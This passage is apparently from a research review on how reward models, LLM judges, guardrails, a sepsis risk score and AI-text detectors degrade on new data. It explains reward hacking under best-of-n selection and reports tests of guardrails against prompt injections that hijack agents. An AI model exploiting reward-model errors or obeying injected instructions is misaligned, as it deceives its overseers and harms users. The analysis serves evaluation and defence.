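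Measured this way, the loss averaged 5.2 points across all six collections and two model families. The losses imply an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness collection, models trained on either of the other two harmlessness collections did better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

Like ASAP's prompts, these collections differ in several ways at once. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and only 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the answers in both of those collections, while GPT-4 compared them in UltraFeedback. The shift between collections therefore probably combines unfamiliar answers with concept shift, a change in what makes one answer better than another.

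Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Researchers use it to investigate how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. With labels from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 75.7 percent on HelpSteer3, better than its teacher's 74.0 percent. On Anthropic Helpful it reached 54.4 percent, barely better than guessing. Across all the collections, though, using weak labels added only 1.15 points to the average loss of 5.2. Most of the loss came from the change of collection, and better labels from the old collection would not have prevented that part.

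The team's own method penalises training that moves the model's internal representations far from where they started. It raised accuracy on this transfer from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, about the same as training on the original labels. With Qwen models, the penalty lowered accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4 to 56.8 percent, so it isn't a dependable fix.

### When the best answer depends on the request

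*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models score answers according to what a particular user wants, whereas most tests of reward models assume that one answer is better for everyone. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question, written in different styles, and four user prompts that each make a different answer the right one. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, and a request to explain it to teenagers at a community workshop calls for a long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the model ranks the answers in the same order when the wording changes.

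| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to verify each answer | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

Out of 24 set-ups, the Skywork model was the best at ranking pairs, and the much larger Qwen3-235B was the best, by a negligible margin, at the harder task of choosing the best of four. Qwen3-235B rarely gave the same ranking when the request was reworded, so the large general model was no more accurate here than the Skywork model and much less stable. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with a scoring head ranked 62.7 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for an implicit version, which supports Razin and colleagues' finding about scoring heads.

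These failures are consistent with the earlier results suggesting that reward models give too little weight to the user prompt. An essay scorer has the same fault if its score does not depend on whether the essay answers the question. But language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some of the rankings counted as wrong may be reasonable.

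A reward model's result on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its result on another, even when the first is good. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on rewritten prompts, using the pairs of answers on which two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which model was right. Four of the ten also appear in Zhou and Li's results. The two that did best in those results, both from the Skywork V2 series, came seventh and last in the 2026 comparison.

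The last-placed model agreed with Claude only 24.9 percent of the time. The test contains only disputed pairs, so the average for all ten models is necessarily close to 50 percent, and the low score doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. Claude, the judge, is also a language model and may have preferences of its own.

### How using a reward model creates the shift

An essay scorer's inputs shift when someone sets a new topic, but a reward model's inputs can shift because of how the developer uses its scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this happens. People compare answers from a language model, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. After each update, the reward model scores answers that are less like the ones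 people compared.

Essay scoring has a mild form of this, as the essay with 37 repetitions of the same paragraphs shows. But a student usually gets one attempt and never sees the score during the exam. A language model in training gets feedback on many thousands of answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

Selection alone can cause the problem, even if the language model never changes. In **best-of-n sampling**, the system generates *n* answers to a user prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer:

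- 70 percent are weak, with a true quality of 0.3 and a reward of 0.3.
- 29 percent are good, with a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.9.
- 1 percent are long, confident and wrong, with a true quality of 0.1 and a reward of 1.0.

The reward model is wrong only about the third kind. If two random answers differ in kind, it ranks them correctly 95 percent of the time, which would look excellent in validation. The system returns a wrong answer whenever at least one of the *n* answers is of the third kind, with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It returns a weak answer only if all *n* are weak, with probability 0.7ⁿ.

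| Answers generated (*n*) | Chance of returning a good answer | Chance of returning a confidently wrong one | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 72% | 4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 74% | 26% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Selection helps at first because it replaces weak answers with good ones. Beyond about ten answers, it mostly replaces good answers with wrong ones, and at 100 the system does worse than if it had returned its first answer. The average reward keeps rising throughout, and because it is the only number the developer sees, the system appears to improve steadily. This is more misleading than an essay scorer that fails without warning.

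The effect of optimisation depends on which outputs the reward model misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar example with five possible outputs. When the reward model overrated rare bad outputs, optimisation first improved results and then made them worse. When its largest error was on an output that was already common, both selection and training made results worse from the start.

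Real systems show the same rise and fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They optimised language models against one reward model and measured the results with a stronger one that stood in for true preferences. The scores from the stronger model eventually fell as optimisation continued, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which trains the language model on the rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern as common in best-of-n.

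Sometimes the true reward does not improve even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A reward built from surface features is easy to exploit, so this case shows how far the two rewards can diverge but does not show how often a good reward model would fail.

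To limit the damage, developers using reinforcement learning commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the starting model, which keeps answers closer to those that people compared. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a softer version that picks one of the *n* answers at random, favouring those with higher rewards. Both methods reduce the harm but give up some of the benefit of optimisation.

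Another option is to keep retraining the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current language model is likely to produce. This is importance weighting, which failed for three of Leong's four safety classifiers because the weights were hard to estimate. Here the developer can calculate them, since both the starting model and the current one assign a probability to every answer. The method clearly improved on standard training for summaries and chatbot answers, but it can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old comparisons.

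New human checks can fill that gap as long as people check the answers that the system selects, because optimisation makes the reward model's worst errors common and therefore easy to find. In the example above, a reviewer who reads 20 random answers has an 82 percent chance of seeing none of the confidently wrong ones. A reviewer who reads 20 answers, each selected from 100, would see about 13 confidently wrong ones.

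### Judges that meet newer models

A language model can also act as a judge, reading a question and two answers and writing a verdict. Many developers fine-tune a smaller model for this job, and its training answers can only come from models that already exist. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how such a judge performs on answers from newer models and on new questions.

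The study used two sets of questions with known answers, one of olympiad-style maths problems and one of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which got 17 to 26 percent of the maths problems right, and a newer, stronger group, which got 42 to 50 percent. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model was better.

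The team fine-tuned three language models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using example verdicts from GPT-4o. They tried three training methods: imitating correct verdicts, learning to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones (DPO), and combining the two. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the team showed each judge every pair in both orders and gave it credit only if it was right both times.

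Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. On the maths problems, judges trained on the newer answers nearly always did worse on the older ones, although both sets used the same questions. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but that can't fully explain why judges tended to do best on the kind of answer they were trained on.

Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case. With DPO, it raised accuracy on those answers by 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge and by 4.3 points for one of the smaller ones. Training by imitation alone brought only small gains. The retrained judges were about as good on the older answers as the judges they replaced. For two of the three models, updating an old judge with a short round of extra training worked nearly as well as training a new one.

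Nearly all the judges did worse on questions absent from their training data than on new answers to familiar questions, even when the same models wrote the answers. The largest judge had the biggest drops. One plausible reason is that a judge can learn the correct answer to a training question and then look for it. Its accuracy on familiar questions would then be a poor guide to its ability to follow an argument. The losses were smaller on multiple-choice questions than on maths, so no single figure from Singh and colleagues' results would apply to every judge.

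A judge that works only from written instructions has no training answers to go out of date, but it may not follow the instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether answers to medical questions met a criterion. They then reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8 percent of cases for answers by one model and 32.2 percent for answers by another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't, the verdict flipped in 37.7 percent of cases.

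Qwen2.5-7B is a small judge, and stronger judges would probably do better. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and answers, so some of the reversals may have been faulty. The test is still useful because a developer can run it on any judge without asking people to mark anything. Someone only has to confirm that each criterion has been reversed.

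## Do the lessons hold for guardrails, medical scores and detectors of AI text?

Guardrails, medical risk scores and detectors of AI-written text can do well in their developers' tests but badly in use, as essay scorers can. But the causes vary, and some checks that work for essays are hard to carry out elsewhere.

### A guardrail outside its own domain

Llama Guard 3 classifies text by the kind of harm it contains, such as violence or hate. Companies also want guardrails for AI agents, which are language models that can send emails, transfer money or edit files. An outsider can try to hijack an agent with an injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent reads.

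*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 agent actions and on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 injected instructions. The guardrail flagged 85 percent of the violations in the curated set but only 54 percent of the injected instructions. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were almost the same, at 9 and 10 percent, so the gap isn't explained by the guardrail flagging more readily on one set.

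Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful text only partly cover the things an agent shouldn't do. The size of the gap is uncertain, because 54 percent is only 19 of 35 instructions and the true rate could be from 38 to 70 percent. Llama Guard was also given only the text of each instruction. A request to forward a file is normal if the user typed it and an attack if it came from a stranger's email, even if the wording is identical. An essay scorer without access to the source text has a similar problem.

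In another experiment, Ray gave general language models the missing information. Each of 123 pairs contained the same action and wording, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A model with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in only 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model got 116 pairs right, so extra context helps only if the model can use it.

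Changing the format of the input can hurt performance even more. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on logs of agents' actions and on cases where the guardrail had to apply a written policy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe cases that are flagged.

| Guardrail | Agent logs (ATBench) | Agent policies (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
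|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10 | 4 | 57 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7 | 60 | 13 |
| AgentDoG 4B, designed for agent logs | 71 | 61 | 66 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, designed for policies | 7 | 88 | 72 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, retrained on five formats | 66 | 65 | 75 |

On eight tests with ordinary user prompts and answers, the small Qwen3Guard model had scored between 66 and 86. If at least half of its flags on the agent logs were correct, an F1 of 10 means the model caught only about 5 percent of the unsafe cases. Its calibration error rose from under 10 points on every ordinary test to between 40 and 49 points on the new ones. A company that sent only low-confidence decisions to a person would have missed many of these errors.

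Pham and colleagues' remedy resembles Bexte and colleagues' cross-topic pairs. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent logs, then trained Qwen3Guard to represent different versions of the same case similarly. They also penalised the model when its confidence didn't match how well it classified the other versions. F1 rose by an average of 45 points on the new formats and fell by only 0.35 points on the ordinary tests. Calibration error dropped below 10 points. But the training data included invented agent logs, so ATBench was no longer a completely new kind of input. The final scores are also less impressive than the gains, because a model that flagged every case would score an F1 of 67 on a test where half the cases are unsafe.

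### Guardrails in other languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guardrails in ten African languages. They started from questions by experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote rules for how an assistant should handle each question, and two other models wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed or broke them. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations. These are some of the F1 scores:

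| Guardrail | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |

Results in English poorly predicted results in other languages. The two versions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard differed by 2 points in English, but by 26 when everything was in an African language, where the larger model did worse. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, lost no accuracy, but it was still less accurate in African languages than the smaller GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A scorer can lose little accuracy on new data simply because it was not very accurate to begin with.

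Some of the apparent loss may come from the translations, since a mistranslated conversation might no longer break the rule it was meant to break. Abdullahi and colleagues removed low-quality translations and dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its translations were poor. This filtering makes the remaining results more reliable, but dropping Tumbuka leaves out a language that guardrails may handle especially badly.

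*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with safeguards in other languages only slightly behind those in English. It used human judgements of language models' answers, not the decisions of separate guardrails, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that English benchmarks can't certify performance in other languages. It therefore tests its multilingual guardrail throughout development on an outside benchmark in 17 languages, and changes the mix of training data if detection improves in English while false alarms rise on that benchmark.

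### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model in 2018 that regularly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test of Epic's sepsis model, published in 2021, on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18 percent of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

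Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a hypothetical set-up, and that each health system needs to set its own. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more cases of sepsis. Its AUROC would have stayed the same, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

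Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which better explains much of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. The drop in AUROC therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition of the correct answer. An essay scorer tested on a new topic with a new rubric would face the same two changes.

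*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a study of 77,000 adult patients in which the tool's accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

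Like the toy scorer's topic words, those orders predict the right answer in validation data. Unlike topic words, which fail on a new topic, a doctor's orders predict sepsis at any hospital. But they fail early in a patient's stay, when a warning would be most useful. Testing the model at another hospital wouldn't have revealed this if the test had included scores from after the doctors acted.

Becker's Hospital Review reports on another study that also found that warnings from Epic's model came late. Epic replied that its model was the most accurate of the scoring systems in that study, which may be true but doesn't make a late warning more useful.

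Later tests at other hospitals also fell short of Epic's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with 0.72 at the best site. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network. Among those nine, the two with the highest sepsis rates, about 12 percent of cases each, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, and the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8.

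A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower AUROC by itself, so the patients must differ in some other way. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

### What the new version fixed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients.

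| Health system | AUROC, old version to new | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | new: 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | new: 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | new: 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | new: 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same visits, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. The new version also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. They found no sign that accuracy differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what local sepsis rates would explain.

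The thresholds still didn't carry over. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer, even though its AUROC would have stayed at 0.82. Shire and Kim's probes failed in the same way after model updates. Because all four health systems had fine-tuned the model, the study can't show how well it works at a hospital that doesn't fine-tune it.

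Unlike essay marks, the sepsis labels depend on the care a patient received. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it misses sepsis that nobody treated. An alert can also prompt a doctor to take both steps, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model arrived.

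Hospitals can also face unplanned shifts. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that alerts from the old version jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The patients may well have been sicker, so the jump alone doesn't show that the model had become less accurate.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

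Many detectors of AI-written text treat predictable wording (low perplexity) as a sign of AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 American eighth-graders' essays from the ASAP dataset. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

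Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary caused the false positives. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the average false-positive rate fell to 12 percent. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose to 57 percent. The second figure is questionable as a false-positive rate, because ChatGPT had rewritten part of the text. But the detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had rewritten those, so they can't simply have been recognising its edits.

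The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model. The two groups of essays also differed in topic, purpose and the writers' ages. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that its false-positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

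Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different writers by comparing each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with a version edited by a native-speaking professional. The table shows how often five of the 13 detectors they tested flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which are very unlikely to contain ChatGPT's writing.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
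|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing reduced false positives for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT. If non-native phrasing caused the false positives, editing should have reduced them for both detectors. The edits changed vocabulary and sentence length only slightly, so this is a weaker test than comparing native and non-native writers. It still shows that no single explanation of the bias fits every detector.

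Log-rank's result probably reflects a threshold unsuited to academic writing. All these manuscripts were human-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have matched Binoculars' seemingly excellent result.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) also supports the original warning, citing a test of sixteen detectors that flagged essays by English learners more often. In another study it cites, an audit of four detectors on 1,992 texts, open detectors flagged up to 78 percent of human writing, while one commercial detector still worked when its false-positive rate was capped at 0.5 percent. The paper criticises research that looks for unfairness only in characteristics of the writer, because the conditions in which people write may matter too. There is strong evidence that some detectors unfairly flag non-native writers, but the size of the problem depends heavily on the detector,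 and the cause remains unsettled.

Dialect can cause similar errors. Toxicity classifiers have flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than other harmless posts, partly because the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake. New labels from similar raters wouldn't expose this bias. *BAID* (2025) includes dialect among seven kinds of bias to check for in AI-text detectors.

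### How the settings differ

| | Essay scorer | Guardrail | Sepsis score | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the shift announced?** | Usually, when someone sets a new task | Rarely | A new hospital is, a pandemic isn't | Rarely |
| **Do correct labels arrive?** | Yes, if someone pays raters | Seldom | Usually, but treatment affects them | Almost never |
| **How rare are the cases that matter?** | Every essay needs a mark | Often very rare | About 2 to 12 percent of visits | Unknown |
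| **Do people adapt to the scorer?** | A little | Constantly | Staff may change what they order or ignore alerts | Yes, by rewriting text |
| **What does an error cost?** | A wrong mark, sometimes correctable | A blocked user or a harmful action | A missed illness or wasted staff time | A false accusation or undetected cheating |

### Practices that carry over

Testing on whole held-out domains carries over well. It exposed Qwen3Guard's failure on agent logs and the differences between hospitals, which a random sample of familiar data would not have revealed. Choosing what to hold out is difficult. A testing company knows its next task will be another essay question, but a hospital has to hold out both other hospitals' patients and the information that arrives after doctors act, and a guardrail's next domain may be one nobody has thought of.

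Reporting results by group is just as useful, and it is easier for AI-text detectors than for essay scorers. When an essay scorer gives one group higher scores, researchers have to ask whether that group's essays were better. A detector should label every essay written before ChatGPT as human-written, so if it flags one group's essays more often, the extra flags are errors, whatever caused them.

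These errors can make a flag weaker evidence of AI use in one group than in another. Suppose 10 percent of students in each of two groups use AI, and a detector catches 80 percent of them. If it also flags 5 percent of honest students in the first group, 36 percent of the flagged students in that group are innocent. If it flags 20 percent of honest students in the second group, 69 percent of those flagged are innocent. A school that treats every flag as equally strong evidence would be much less fair to the second group.

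Fresh human labels are useful here only where people can work out the right answer. Doctors can review patients' records, which is more reliable than the automatic criteria used in most sepsis studies. People can also judge a guardrail's decisions if they can see who gave each instruction. Privacy rules may prevent this, a problem *CorrectGuard* tries to get around.

People checking an AI-text detector may not be able to tell who wrote an essay by rereading it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites evidence that five experienced readers made one mistake on 300 articles, but also a Japanese survey in which people correctly identified only 31.5 percent of human-written texts. Texts written under supervision or before ChatGPT have more reliable labels of who wrote them, although the pre-ChatGPT texts will become less like current writing every year.

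### Practices that weaken

Texas can validate its scoring engine on each new question because it knows the question in advance. A hospital can similarly test a sepsis score by running it silently on its own patients before switching on the alerts, though the pandemic showed that approval based on such a test may not stay valid. A guardrail's developer can approve it for a particular language or type of agent, but can't list every kind of request the guardrail will receive.

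Random double scoring becomes less useful as the important cases become rarer. At MetroHealth, where about 2 percent of visits involved sepsis, a random 1,000 visits would include only about 20 cases. Harmful requests to a guardrail may be far rarer. For an AI-text detector, a second reader might only add another guess about whether AI wrote the text.

Any check that relies on past data becomes less reliable when the behavior it checks changes. In Liang and colleagues' study, detectors caught up to 100 percent of the admission essays ChatGPT wrote, but at most 13 percent after it was asked to rewrite them in more literary language. Agents can also change their behavior without trying to evade a check. Ray ran an agent through 389 pairs of attempts, one with a guardrail and one without. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the guardrail, but in five it succeeded only with it, because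 blocking one action had led the agent to take different ones. Scoring a fixed set of recorded actions would not have revealed those five.

### Is essay scoring too orderly a model?

Essay scoring is arguably a special case. Every student answers the same set question, and trained raters can usually agree on roughly what score an essay deserves. A student's next essay rarely depends on the machine's last mark. Guardrails, sepsis scores and AI-text detectors each lack at least some of these conditions. Many of their failures also had little to do with anything like a new essay topic. Llama Guard had no way to identify who had given an instruction, and Epic's first model looked accurate partly because its evaluation included scores produced after doctors had already acted.

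The size of the loss on a new essay topic is therefore almost no guide to how much accuracy a guardrail will lose in another language. Essay scoring is more useful as a case where failures should be easy to catch. Massachusetts had human marks for a tenth of its essays, and a teacher still noticed the faulty scores before the state did. An operator with fewer labels and rarer cases should expect to miss failures of that size. But a fix that works for essay scoring may fail where new tasks arrive unannounced and labels are hard to get.
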